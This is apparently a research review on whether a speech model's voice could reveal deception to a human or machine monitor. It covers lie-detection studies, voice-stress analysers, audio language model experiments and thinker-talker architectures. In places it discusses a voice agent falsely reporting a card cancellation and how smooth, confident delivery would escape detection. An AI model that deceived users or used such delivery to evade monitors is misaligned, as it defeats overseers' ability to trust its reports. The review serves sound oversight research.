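The courtroom labels come from trial outcomes. A guilty verdict counts as evidence that the speaker was lying in the clip, and an acquittal or exoneration as evidence that the speaker was telling the truth. But a guilty defendant can say many true things on the stand, an acquittal may mean only that the prosecution failed to prove its case, and courts also convict innocent people. Worse, jurors often watch the testimony before they decide. If they tend to convict defendants who look or sound shifty, a detector could score well by learning what makes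 jurors suspicious, even if shiftiness had nothing to do with lying.

Recognising people may also have helped the networks. Only some of the courtroom speakers contributed both true and false clips. If a convicted defendant's clips were split between the training and test sets, a network could get the test clips right by matching the face or the room. In the laboratory set, the same people told both truths and lies, so recognising a face would be much less useful, and the networks' accuracy from the picture was only about 55%. This difference is consistent with the networks recognising people but doesn't prove it, because the two sets differ in many other ways.

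Miah and colleagues also tried MERaLiON-AudioLLM, an audio language model, without training it to detect lies. Using sound alone, it was right about 67% of the time on the courtroom clips and 49% on the laboratory clips. Judging by its scores on the laboratory clips, it gave nearly everyone in them the same answer.

### How well machines do with the words alone

A voice-based detector should be judged against one that reads a transcript. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of work on automated detectors of human lies from words. It excludes studies of vocal cues, and includes studies of several channels only if they report a separate result for text.

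Loconte and colleagues pooled 3,653 models tested on 97 datasets and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when truths and lies are equally common. Newer technology made little difference. BERT-type models, which researchers usually train further on examples of lies, beat simple statistical classifiers by 3.5 percentage points. Large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for a verdict, did 1.2 points worse than the simple classifiers. Careful manual coding of statements also reaches about 70%, which led them to propose a ceiling of 70–75% under current research methods.

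Accuracy varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of data. After adjusting for other features of the studies, the predicted accuracy was 80.5% for online experiments but only 62.0% for in-person experiments, which are more like the speech studies described above. The in-person estimate is very imprecise, with a range of 45% to 76%. Because accuracy depends so much on the data, comparing 62% for voice on MU3D with 74.4% for words in general does not show that voice is 12 points worse.

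Some of the text results also reflect shortcuts. A quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers. A classifier can do well on these by learning how the two groups of writers differ, without learning anything about deception.

Only 36 of the 289 reports (12.46%) used statements whose truth someone could fully verify, for example because the speaker was describing a video that the researchers also had. In another 110, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to do so. In 75, they inferred deception from something else, such as a verdict or a human rater's impression. Accuracy was 5.7 points higher when the truth-or-lie labels were based on instructions than when they were verifiable. Loconte and colleagues suggest that assigning people to lie may separate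 truth from deception more cleanly than in real life, where people mix the two.

Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on average when researchers tested models on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Fewer than a quarter of the models were tested this way, and some of those failed completely. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which models that could detect false opinions fell to chance level on false statements about intentions.

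The models also performed poorly when the numbers of truths and lies were unequal. When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, their predicted accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% a program would get by always choosing the more common class. Lies may make up less than 10% of a deployed voice agent's statements.

### Training a model to look for conflicts between channels

The detectors described so far received several channels at most, and had to learn any useful conflict between them without being explicitly trained to look for it. In *ThinkDeception*, Song, Liang and colleagues (2026) explicitly trained a model to look for conflicts, which makes it the closest thing to a mismatch-based detector in the research on humans.

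One lie detector is based on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts text, sound and video. Its dataset contains about 10,000 examples, some 50 hours in total, from four existing sets of deception videos. Software measured facial movements, pitch, speech rate and prosody. A larger model then used these measurements to write a step-by-step analysis of each clip, which psychologists reviewed. Each analysis covers the words, the face and the voice in turn, then any conflicts between them, and ends with a verdict. In a published example, the model's output describes a conflict between a speaker's attempt to justify something and "acoustic tremors and visual masking behaviors".

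The model first learned to imitate the written analyses. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it produced several analyses of a clip and earned rewards for reaching the right verdict, following the format, describing the face and voice accurately, and handling conflicts in the intended way. Easier clips came first. Song and colleagues treated a lie as easy if both the face and the voice revealed it, and as hard if neither did and the only clue was a conflict between channels.

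Before this training, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was right 49.2% of the time on average across the four sets. Imitation raised this to 58.0%, and reinforcement learning with rewards only for the verdict and the format raised it to 67.4%. The full method reached 73.8%. Song and colleagues report a lead of 8.52 points over the best earlier detector, but that detector's individual scores average 63.6%, so the lead should be about ten points.

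Song and colleagues also tested the model on two sets they had kept out of its training. It was right 71.2% of the time on the courtroom clips and 69.4% of the time on clips from *Box of Lies*, a talk-show game in which guests bluff about hidden objects. The best earlier detectors scored 60.4% and 58.8%. This test is harder than most used for lie detectors, and the improvement is large. However, the courtroom result relies on the doubtful labels, and with 121 clips its margin of error is about eight points either way.

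The evidence is weaker that conflicts between channels explain the improvement. When Song and colleagues removed the reward for handling conflicts, average accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 70.9%, and accuracy on *Box of Lies* rose from 69.4% to 71.1%. The model could still look for conflicts without this reward, however, because it had learned to do so by imitation.

The reward also has a flaw, because the model could learn to describe conflicts whenever it was about to answer "deceptive". If a clip was labelled deceptive and the model had found no suspicious sign in any single channel, it gained a point for describing a conflict and lost a point for failing to. If the clip was labelled truthful, it lost a point for describing one. A separate judge model compared the descriptions of the face and voice with the measurements, but the conflict reward depended on the label and not on whether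 a conflict was present. The model's explanations sound like evidence for the mismatch idea, but they may have been written to fit the verdict.

Song and colleagues compare training stages and rewards but do not vary the channels (words, voice and picture), so their comparisons also leave open whether the voice mattered. A mismatch between a smile and the words would count as much as one between the tone and the words. Researchers could test the voice's effect by substituting a different reading of the same words, keeping the picture unchanged, and checking whether the verdict changed.

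### Voice-stress analysers

Companies have been selling voice-based lie detectors to police forces for years. Two of the best-known are the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) and Layered Voice Analysis (LVA). Both rely on a version of the arousal mechanism, and their software is supposed to measure changes in the voice that a listener may not be able to hear.

*Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007) tested both products on 319 men who had just been arrested in Oklahoma. Interviewers asked the men whether they had recently used marijuana, cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine or PCP, and then collected urine samples. The samples provided an independent check on the answers of people who had a real reason to lie, which most research on lying lacks.

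On average across the five drugs, the programs flagged 15% of the lies and 8.5% of the truths. LVA flagged 21% of the lies and 5% of the truths, while CVSA flagged 8% of the lies and 10% of the truths. The LVA average depends heavily on the results for opiates and PCP, which very few men lied about, and Damphousse and colleagues urged caution about those two results.

They also compared readings by their own interviewers, who had taken the usual week of training, with readings by the companies' experts. The counts below combine the answers about all five drugs:

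| Product | Who read the output | Lies flagged | Truths flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSA | Interviewers | 16 of 81 (19.8%) | 78 of 763 (10.2%) |
| CVSA | Company expert | 7 of 36 (19.4%) | 102 of 379 (26.9%) |
| LVA | Interviewers | 10 of 67 (14.9%) | 32 of 667 (4.8%) |
| LVA | Company experts | 3 of 68 (4.4%) | 45 of 668 (6.7%) |

A useless device would flag lies and truths at the same rate. When the interviewers read the output, both products flagged lies more often than truths. This might reflect a weak signal, but the interviewers had also met the men and could have picked up hints from them. The experts should have been better at finding a real signal in the output, yet they flagged truths more often than lies. The CVSA expert also declined to judge about half the recordings because of problems with the sound.

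Even the better results would have little practical use. The interviewers' LVA readings were correct for 87% of answers, but someone who called every answer true would have been correct for 91%.

Supporters of the technology had dismissed earlier laboratory tests because the stakes were low, and the jail study was a response to that objection. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) reports that officials from both companies approved the questions and the format in advance. The institute, which funded the study, put the overall accuracy of the two programs at about 50%.

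Another common reply is that the devices detect stress, not lies. Criminal Legal News reported in 2025 that developers of CVSA generally say it picks up "microtremors" caused by the stress of trying to mislead someone. But Nemesysco, the company behind LVA, has advertised "easy access to truth verification in real time", according to Discover Magazine's *More Bad News for Voice Lie Detection*.

*Stress and Deception in Speech* (Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues, 2009) also tested the narrower claim that LVA detects stress. The study used recordings of truthful and deceptive speech, and of speech under high and low stress. Two scientists trained by the manufacturer and two instructors it supplied analyzed the recordings without knowing which were which. Their hit rates were between 42% and 56%, and their false-alarm rates between 40% and 65%. LVA did no better at detecting stress than at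 detecting lies. A 2007 review of scientific tests by the phoneticians Anders Eriksson and Francisco Lacerda had already concluded that such machines performed at chance level.

Even a perfect stress detector would miss a liar who felt calm. It would also flag innocent people who were frightened, and the arousal mechanism's problems with speech models would still apply.

CVSA's manufacturer said in 2008 that more than 1,400 US law enforcement agencies used the product, at an average cost of $11,500 for equipment and training. One reason for its appeal may be that people lie less when they think a machine will catch them. In the jail study, 14% of the men who tested positive for a drug had denied using any, compared with 40% in an earlier survey at the same jail without the devices. Interviewers in both studies told the men they would have to give a urine sample, but the earlier survey was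 four times as long and questioned different men, so the devices may not explain the whole difference. Any reduction in lying that the devices caused came from the men's belief in them, so a fake device might have had the same effect.

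## Experiments on whether listeners can hear a mismatch

A mismatch between words and tone can help an overseer only if a listener, human or machine, notices it and interprets it correctly. Lie-detection tests don't separate these two steps, because a listener who misses a lie may have missed the cue or misread it. Perception experiments can separate them, because researchers can design a voice to specification and ask people or models how they interpret it. None of the experiments below used a model that was deceiving anyone, so they test only how listeners perceive and interpret speech.

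### One vocal pattern for doubt and dishonesty

Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, worked out what makes a voice sound dishonest. They recorded made-up words and used software to vary the pitch, loudness and timing at random, rather than asking actors to imitate liars. Twenty French-speaking listeners each heard 880 pairs, each made up of two versions of the same word from the same speaker, and picked the version that sounded more dishonest. In a separate session a week apart, they heard the same pairs and picked the version that sounded more certain.

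The researchers then used a method called reverse correlation. For each listener, they averaged the pitch at 12 points in the word across all the versions that the listener had judged dishonest, and compared this with the average for the other versions. Random changes that made no difference to the listener cancel out, leaving the pitch contour that influenced the choices. They repeated the calculation for loudness and timing.

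The patterns for dishonesty and doubt were almost the same. A voice sounded both doubtful and dishonest if its pitch rose towards the end, its syllables began softly and the speech was slow. Average pitch had no reliable effect, although it is one of the few vocal features with some link to actual lying in *Cues to deception*. Listeners chose the same version for "honest" and "certain" 61% of the time, not far below the 66% of the time they gave the same answer when they judged the honesty of the same pair twice.

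If lying and uncertainty produce the same pattern, a listener can't tell them apart from the pattern alone. This is a problem for speech models, because an honest model whose voice expressed its uncertainty would sound deceptive.

Listeners agreed less about how to interpret a voice when they were told that the speaker might be bluffing. Goupil and colleagues applied the patterns to recordings and told one group of 20 people that the speakers had been answering questions of varying difficulty. Seventeen of them rated the voices with the reliable pattern as more certain, and nobody did the reverse. Another group of 20 heard that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight thought the doubtful-sounding speakers were lying, seven thought the confident-sounding ones were, and five made no clear distinction. The seven probably expected a bluffer to put on a confident voice. An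 overseer who knows that developers can train a model to sound confident has the same reason to distrust a confident voice.

English and Spanish speakers with no exposure to French rated the certainty of the voices in the same way. In a memory test, French listeners also remembered words slightly better if the voice had the unreliable pattern, even though nobody had mentioned honesty. Goupil and colleagues think the pattern is a natural sign of mental effort, which would explain why people notice it automatically and across languages. But nobody was lying in these recordings, so the experiments can't show that liars produce the pattern.

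### Voices that people trust

Chen and colleagues tested whether impressions like these are accurate, using interview answers from the Columbia corpus, where they knew which answers were lies. They had 431 online raters judge 5,340 answers, with three raters for each. The raters were right 49.93% of the time, and only 50.75% of the time even when all three agreed.

Chen and colleagues then compared the features of trusted answers with the features of true ones. Some of the results were:

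| Feature of the answer | Effect on raters | Link with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Faster speech | More trust | None found |
| Higher average loudness | More trust | None found |
| Higher maximum pitch | More trust | More common in lies |
| More variable pitch | More trust | More common in lies |
| More variable loudness | Less trust | More common in lies |
| More "um" and "uh" | Less trust | More common in lies |
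| Longer delay before the first real word | Less trust | None found |

The delays are not quite comparable, because the raters' recordings left out the silence between the question and the answer.

Eleven measures of prosody and voice quality were linked to raters' trust. Only three were also valid signs of honesty, and two, both related to pitch, were linked to honesty in the opposite direction. With features of the words included, 20 of 31 were valid. The raters' instincts were therefore much better about words than about the voice, but still not good enough for them to do better than guessing.

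Nearly half of the raters said they listened to the tone or pattern of the voice. Neither this nor any of the other 18 strategies they mentioned was associated with better accuracy. Raters who tried to judge the speaker's confidence did about three percentage points worse than average, but with so many strategies to compare, one such result could easily be due to chance.

Accent also affected trust. Raters believed 74% of the answers from native English speakers and 67% of those from native Mandarin speakers, although both groups had been told to lie on half of the questions. Listeners might therefore trust the same statement from a speech model less in one accent than in another.

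The lies that fooled the raters were louder, faster and steadier in volume, with fewer hesitations, than the ones that didn't. A company would probably want its voice agent to sound like that anyway. If so, listeners would trust the agent's false statements as much as its true ones, even without any attempt to hide a lie.

Listeners in both experiments trusted loud, fast speech. Goupil and colleagues' listeners distrusted variable pitch, but the raters of the Columbia answers trusted it. The first group heard isolated nonsense words and the second heard real answers, so how people interpret a vocal feature may depend heavily on its context.

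### Human habits applied to synthetic voices

People who know that a voice might be synthetic could listen differently. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to classify 16 clips from the opening of scam phone calls as human or AI. Each of four scripts had a calm and an urgent version, and both versions were read once by a person and once by a synthetic voice. Every script was a scam, so the experiment did not test whether people could recognise a lie.

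Participants were right only 37.5% of the time. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. On their own, these results suggest that participants heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. But Bhatti and colleagues also report a d′ of about zero, which would mean that participants heard no useful difference. The two results don't fit together well, since 37.5% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of roughly −0.6. With 22 listeners, two human speakers and two synthetic voices, a quirk of one voice could change the score substantially. The safest conclusion is that these participants could not recognise the synthetic voices, not that people reliably misjudge them.

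The participants' explanations are more useful than the score. They relied on pauses, filler words, rhythm and emotional expression, and often felt moderately or highly confident when they were wrong. But the researchers had written identical "ums" and "uhs" into the scripts for human and synthetic speakers, so the presence of these fillers could not help listeners tell them apart.

A listener who takes an "um" from a speech model as a sign of lying could make the same mistake, since a developer may have added the "um" to make the voice sound natural.

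### Models that follow the words

An overseer could instead ask an audio language model, which takes sound as input and answers questions about it, whether a voice fits its words. Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, tested this ability with VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 synthetic clips in which the words make a false claim about the voice. For example, an elderly-sounding speaker might claim to be a child, or a speaker whose pitch is falling might say it is rising. The model has to answer a multiple-choice question about the voice, and the options include the correct answer and the one that the words suggest.

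The 12 models averaged 15.33% accuracy and chose the answer suggested by the words 64.34% of the time. Nine of the ten tasks had four options and the other had two, so random guessing would score about 27%. Only Audio Flamingo 2 did better, with 30.85%, because it scored 99% on identifying the speaker's gender. It averaged 23% on the other nine tasks. GPT-4o Audio followed the words on 81.55% of the clips and was right on 8.60%.

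The emotion task is the closest to a mismatch between words and tone, since a speaker might sound sad while saying they are happy. GPT-4o Audio got none of the 200 clips right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 6%, but Kimi-Audio got 79%. The researchers had kept only the clips whose intended emotion a separate classifier could recognise, so the results show that models can do this task at least when the emotion is clear.

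The question may have contributed to the low scores, because it asked how the speaker felt. What people say about their feelings is evidence of how they feel, so it isn't absurd to answer based on their words. This reasoning doesn't apply to questions about pitch or speed.

Pang and colleagues also played some of the models the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves much of the sound. GPT-4o Audio's accuracy rose to 43.9%, and Audio Flamingo 3's rose from 17.4% to 38.8%. These models could pick up a fair amount about the voice when there were no intelligible words to throw them off.

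Training reduced the problem considerably. Some details of the voice are clearest in the middle layers of the audio encoder, the part of a model that processes sound, but most audio language models pass on only the last layer. Pang and colleagues added a component that chooses a mixture of layers to suit the question, then trained the model to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones. Although the training did not include VoxParadox, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on it rose to 65.2%, and the share of clips on which it followed the words fell from 68.5% to 22.6%. All 12 models in the original comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better without these changes.

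### Where the tone gets lost

A model that gives the wrong answer about a voice may never have registered the tone, may have misinterpreted it, or may have represented it correctly and then answered from the words. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, devised a "probe ladder" to distinguish these failures. It follows the tone through the model in three steps:

1. Check whether the tone survives the audio encoder. The researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read the tone from the encoder's activations, and also from the version of them that reaches the language model.
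2. Check whether the language model represents the right category. To do this, they take activations from one of its layers and apply the final calculation that the model normally uses to choose its next word. If the tone is that of a question, "question" should get a higher score than "statement". This technique is called a logit lens.
3. Check whether the answer uses the tone. They compare the model's performance on the recording with its performance on a transcript alone (the baseline), and on a transcript with a written description of the tone (the reference).

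The last step gives a percentage:

recovery = (audio − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

Suppose a model recognises 20% of questions from the transcript alone, 80% when the text describes the tone, and 38% from the recording. The recording adds 18 percentage points and the description adds 60, so the model's recovery is 18/60, or 30%. A recovery of 0% would mean the sound added nothing to the transcript, and 100% would mean it helped as much as the written description.

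Peng and Nuchged tested four models on recordings in which people said the same or nearly the same words as a question or a statement, or with different emotions, so the words alone could not reveal the answer. The three collections of recordings made 12 pairs of a model and a task, but Peng and Nuchged excluded one pair because the model had trained on those recordings.

In eight of the remaining 11 pairs, the logit lens detected the correct tone in the language model, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00 for distinguishing tones. In seven of those eight, the model made too little use of this information in its answers. The exception was Audio Flamingo 3, with 92% recovery on one set of acted emotions. The most extreme failure was DeSTA2.5-Audio, which answered "statement" for every recording unless the text described the tone, even though its activations separated questions from statements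 perfectly.

The other three pairs failed earlier. On both sets of emotional recordings, Phi-4-multimodal lost much of the emotional information before it reached the language model. Qwen2.5-Omni represented emotion only weakly on one of the two sets.

To check whether the hidden information could affect the answers, the researchers changed it directly. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they added the average difference between angry and neutral speech to the activations at one layer. The share of angry clips that the model recognised rose from 37% to 100%. However, such edits also caused the models to misclassify some clips from the opposite category. The edits made the models more likely to give a particular answer, but no better at telling the two tones apart.

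Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that a low recovery doesn't prove that a model is broken, because a model that gives more weight to explicit text would show the same pattern. The evidence is also weaker for questions and statements than for emotions. In three of the four models, a simple classifier could extract only 0.2 to 0.4 bits of information about whether a recording was a question, out of a possible 1 bit.

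Even so, the result matters for using a model as a monitor, because asking it what it heard may reveal less than reading its activations. Detecting deception with probes is a separate problem, and a much harder one than detecting a speaker's tone.

### Sarcasm and false alarms

So far the models have mostly failed to report a tone that was present, but they can also report a mismatch that isn't there. Sarcasm is a good test of this because sarcastic speakers often create a mismatch between their words and tone on purpose.

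In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni on about 1,200 English sitcom clips and 2,700 Mandarin stand-up comedy clips. About half of the clips in each language were sarcastic. The models received either a transcript alone or a transcript with the recording.

Adding the recording made Qwen3-Omni more likely to call a line sarcastic. In English, false alarms rose by 9.8% of all clips and missed sarcasm fell by 7.5%, so the model made slightly more mistakes overall. In Mandarin, false alarms rose by 8.6% and misses fell by 9.7%, a slight improvement. The researchers say in their abstract that audio did not improve the detection of real sarcasm. This seems to conflict with the drop in misses, but misses would also fall if the model just answered "sarcastic" more often. Qwen2.5-Omni showed a similar shift in Mandarin and almost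 none in English.

In one false alarm, Qwen3-Omni's written reasoning described a "clear contradiction between words and tone" in a sincere line. An overseer reading that explanation could not tell from the text that it was wrong.

The sincere lines that the models flagged tended to have a higher pitch and more pauses, or less regular ones, than the sincere lines they passed. Real sarcasm in these recordings sounded different. Sarcastic English lines had a lower pitch than sincere ones. Sarcastic Mandarin lines had more pausing in total and more rises and falls in pitch, but average pitch was not among the main differences.

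To test whether pitch and pauses caused the false alarms, the researchers took other sincere clips that the models had classified correctly. They raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the existing pauses, keeping the changes within the range of the natural recordings. The models then called 19% to 41% of the Mandarin clips and 34% to 61% of the English clips sarcastic. Qwen3-Omni had the highest rate when it received a transcript with a muffled recording that preserved the melody of the voice but not the words. Making the opposite changes to clips the models had wrongly flagged corrected 30% to 56% of the errors.

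The same alterations fooled Gemini 3 Flash much less often, on 5% to 17% of clips. Gemini may have been more robust, but the researchers had designed the alterations around the Qwen models' errors.

Many people also associate a higher voice and awkward pauses with lying. If a model judged honesty by this stereotype, it could flag an honest speaker over a small change in pitch, and a developer could make a dishonest system seem less suspicious by smoothing its delivery. The sarcasm experiment gives a good reason to check for this problem before trusting such a monitor, though it doesn't test for it.

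### Mismatches in ordinary speech

VoxParadox uses contradictions that few people would say aloud. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) instead measured the mismatches already present in three collections of recordings: acted sentences, dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, and online opinion videos.

They described the emotion in each clip with three numbers: valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how excited) and dominance (how much in control). A dictionary of word ratings supplied the numbers for the transcript, and a separate model estimated them from the voice. The mismatch is the distance between the two:

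distance = √[(V<sub>words</sub> − V<sub>voice</sub>)² + (A<sub>words</sub> − A<sub>voice</sub>)² + (D<sub>words</sub> − D<sub>voice</sub>)²]

Jing and Laban converted this distance into a probability that the clip was mismatched, then tested whether models misidentified the speaker's emotion more often as that probability rose.

When GPT-audio received the recordings, an increase of one standard deviation in the mismatch score raised the odds of an error by 15% to 25%, depending on the collection. The effect is modest. A 25% rise in the odds would take GPT-audio's lowest error rate on the acted sentences from 9.3% to about 11.4%.

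Jing and Laban argue that the model has trouble combining two channels that disagree. The acted sentences support this, since a larger mismatch went with more errors when GPT-audio heard the recording and with fewer when it only read the transcript. But on the opinion videos, the mismatch score predicted errors just as well when the model had only the transcript and could not have encountered a conflict, so some of those clips may simply have been hard to classify. The effect was also not clearly present in the other two model families on the *Friends* dialogue or the opinion videos, and its size depended on how the researchers measured emotion in the voice.

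Simple classifiers trained to identify emotions from the six numbers (three for the words and three for the voice) did better on mismatched clips than on matched ones. A mismatch between words and tone can therefore be useful information for a system trained to interpret it.

An overseer would still need to decide what counts as a mismatch, and people don't agree about that. For 180 of the acted clips, two raters judged whether the words and voice conflicted. Their agreement was only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was similar on samples from the other two collections.

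Mismatches also seem to be common. Jing and Laban's published accuracies imply that about 35% of the *Friends* lines they tested were scored as mismatched, though the exact share depends on where they drew the boundary. Sitcom characters surely joke or lie in fewer than a third of their lines, so a monitor that treated every mismatch as suspicious would flag a lot of innocent speech.

### What a monitor would miss and what it would wrongly flag

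The closest thing to a test of a machine monitor is an experiment on manipulation by Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*. They used synthetic voices to read movie dialogues that earlier researchers had labelled manipulative or harmless, then had Qwen2.5-Omni classify the recordings. Manipulation overlaps with deception but is broader. The tactics in the dialogues included intimidation and shaming as well as denial and feigned innocence.

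Qwen2.5-Omni flagged 87 of 250 manipulative dialogues (34.8%) and 16 of 90 harmless ones (17.8%) as manipulative. When it correctly flagged a dialogue, it usually labeled the tactic as intimidation or persuasion. The researchers suspect it was responding to obvious vocal qualities such as sternness and warmth. It rarely labeled the tactic as denial or evasion, which are closer to deception, but these were also much less common in the dialogues.

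In early trials, SALMONN and Gemini 2.5 Pro often flagged harmless dialogues, apparently because the voices sounded agitated, so the researchers left both models out of the main test. Human raters also had difficulty, and agreed with each other less when they heard the dialogues than when they read them.

If Qwen2.5-Omni had the same error rates when judging a voice agent whose statements were false 6.2% of the time, it would miss nearly two thirds of the false statements. Only about one in nine of the statements it flagged would be false.

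If the agent at the bank's card desk in the earlier example falsely reported the cancellation in a quick, steady, confident voice, a human listener would probably believe it, because successful human liars sound like that. A model monitor would find no conflict between words and tone. If the voice did sound troubled, a monitor like most of those tested on VoxParadox might still base its answer on the reassuring words.

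An honest agent that wasn't sure whether the cancellation had gone through might say so slowly, with a rising pitch and a few uneven pauses. Many people would hear the slow, rising delivery as a sign of dishonesty, and a model with the habits found in the sarcasm experiment might report that the tone contradicted the words. The caller would then have more reason to doubt this agent than the one that made a false claim.

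## How a speech model produces its words and its voice

Suppose a bank's voice agent tells a caller, "Your pending replacement card has been canceled," while its model represents this statement as false. The voice can reveal the lie only if information about that representation reaches the part of the system that generates the sound. In some designs, that part receives only text, so no listener could learn more about the lie from the recording than from the text. Other designs pass it more than text, which could include that information.

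### One sentence in three designs

A cascade is a chain of separate programs. A speech recogniser turns the caller's question into text, a text model writes the reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) lists the early versions of Alexa, Siri and ChatGPT's voice mode as cascades. In the bank example, the synthesiser receives seven words and perhaps a setting such as "friendly". It would read them the same way if the agent really had cancelled the card.

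Cascades have drawbacks that led engineers to look for alternatives. In *Moshi*, Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) criticize them for delays of several seconds and for losing everything in the caller's voice that a transcript leaves out. Arora and colleagues add that errors build up from one program to the next, but they still consider cascades a strong baseline for many tasks.

A thinker-talker model produces speech with two connected neural networks, which the Qwen team at Alibaba named the Thinker and the Talker in *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025). The Thinker is a language model that writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The Talker turns the reply into audio tokens, which are codes for short slices of sound, and a decoder turns those into a waveform.

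In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker receives both the text and the Thinker's hidden states, the activations that the Thinker computes as it writes. The Qwen team explains that the Talker has to start speaking before the text is complete, so it must anticipate the tone and attitude of what is coming, which the hidden states implicitly convey. When the Talker starts on "Your", it therefore receives the word along with a long list of numbers that may reflect how the sentence will continue and may also reflect that the sentence is false.

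In the third design, a single model generates the words and the sound together. Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, does this in steps of 80 milliseconds. According to *RetroThinker* (2026), at each step a large network takes in the caller's audio, Moshi's own audio and Moshi's own text, and predicts the next text token. A smaller network then uses the large one's output to predict eight audio tokens. If the sentence about the card lasts three seconds, Moshi generates about 300 audio tokens over 38 steps, but only about ten text tokens for the words. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) notes that most of the text stream is padding that keeps the text aligned with the sound.

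This text stream, which Kyutai calls the "Inner Monologue", is a transcript of the words Moshi is about to say, not a record of private thoughts. The large network's internal state shapes both the words and the voice, so the design doesn't prevent the voice from reflecting something the words leave out. A later section describes experiments that steer Moshi by changing this state.

### What commercial products disclose

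OpenAI's developer guide *Voice Agents* (not the survey of the same name) describes three architectures. The first is a chained pipeline, in which developers can store the transcript and check the text before the customer hears it. The second, the Realtime API, uses one model to interpret audio, decide what to do and reply in speech. In the third, GPT-Live, a live model handles the conversation and passes reasoning and tool use to a separate backend.

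An outsider can't tell from OpenAI's description of the Realtime API whether information about a lie could reach the voice. *Introducing gpt realtime* describes the API as generating audio "directly through a single model", which makes it seem similar to Moshi, but doesn't specify whether the model has a separate speech head or what such a head receives. The Qwen team also describes Qwen2.5-Omni as operating as "a cohesive single model", although it has a distinct Thinker and Talker.

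In GPT-Live, the model that speaks may lack information that the backend has. If the backend falsely reported a cancellation, the live model could repeat the claim with no way to recognise that it was false, so its voice would probably not reveal the deception.

Alibaba discloses more about its models. According to *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Talker no longer receives the Thinker's high-level representations of the text. This change lets a safety filter inspect or rewrite the words before the Talker speaks them. The Qwen team also argues that text tokens and their embeddings carry equivalent information about textual content. That argument is reasonable for deciding which words to pronounce, but it doesn't settle whether the discarded representations also held information about whether those words were true.

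This change narrows the path but may not close it. Qwen3-Omni's Talker still receives the conversation history and features the Thinker derived from the caller's audio and video. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model available through Alibaba's cloud service, lists similar inputs, but a diagram caption also mentions "high-level representations directly from Thinker". The team doesn't specify which representations it means, and they might carry some information about whether the reply is true.

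### When the voice adds nothing to the transcript

A short piece of information theory makes the argument precise. Let M record whether the model represents its statement as false, let T be the text and any style instructions, and let A be the audio. An overseer who already has T wants to know how much A would add. The answer is the conditional mutual information:

I(M;A|T) = Σ p(m,a,t) × log₂[p(a|m,t) / p(a|t)]

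The sum runs over every combination of M, A and T, and gives the average reduction in uncertainty about M, in bits, from hearing the audio after reading the text. In a cascade, the synthesiser's output depends on M only through T, so once the text is fixed, a given recording is equally likely whether or not the model represents the statement as false. This means p(a|m,t) = p(a|t), so in every term the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, and the sum is 0.

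The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which updates the odds of a lie:

odds(lie | text and audio) = odds(lie | text) × p(audio | text, lie) / p(audio | text, no lie)

In a cascade, the last fraction is always 1, so the recording doesn't change the odds calculated from the text. Better microphones, more acoustic features or a larger classifier can't change that.

A caller might still hear a difference between true and false statements. If the text model wrote vaguer sentences when lying, and the synthesiser read vague sentences hesitantly, the agent's lies would sound hesitant on average. But the voice would only carry information already in the text. By the data processing inequality, I(M;A) can't exceed I(M;T) in such a system, so the audio alone can never give an overseer more information about M than the text and instructions do.

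*JoyAI-Talker* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese retailer JD.com, describes a system to which this argument applies. Its Thinker takes the caller's voice as input, estimates attributes such as age and emotional state, and reasons about how to respond. It then writes the reply and, optionally, a plain-language instruction for how to deliver it. It can also insert any of ten sound tokens into the text, including a laugh, a sigh, a cough and an "uhm". The Talker turns all this into speech in a fixed voice. Without an instruction, it picks a style that suits the text.

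JD.com calls the connection between the two parts a "symbolic interface" and lists its narrowness as a limitation, because small details of the caller's pitch and hesitation can't pass through it. But the narrowness is useful to an overseer. If the agent sighs before announcing that the card is canceled, the overseer can check the log to see whether the Thinker asked for the sigh or the Talker chose it based on the text.

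An overseer who has the words but not the instructions might learn something from the voice. Call the words W and the instructions S, so that T consists of both. Then:

I(M;A|W) ≤ I(M;S|W)

The voice can reveal no more about a lie than the Thinker's instructions would. If those instructions tend to specify extra warmth when the Thinker says something it represents as false, the recording reflects them only imprecisely. Reading the instructions directly is easier and more reliable.

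The zero also depends on T covering everything that links M to the voice, and real systems have two links that are easy to overlook, one of which is the caller. An angry caller might make a model more likely to offer false reassurance, and might also make a Talker with access to the caller's audio speak more softly. Soft speech would then correlate with lying even if the Talker had no information about the lie. Comparing replies to similar callers would remove that effect.

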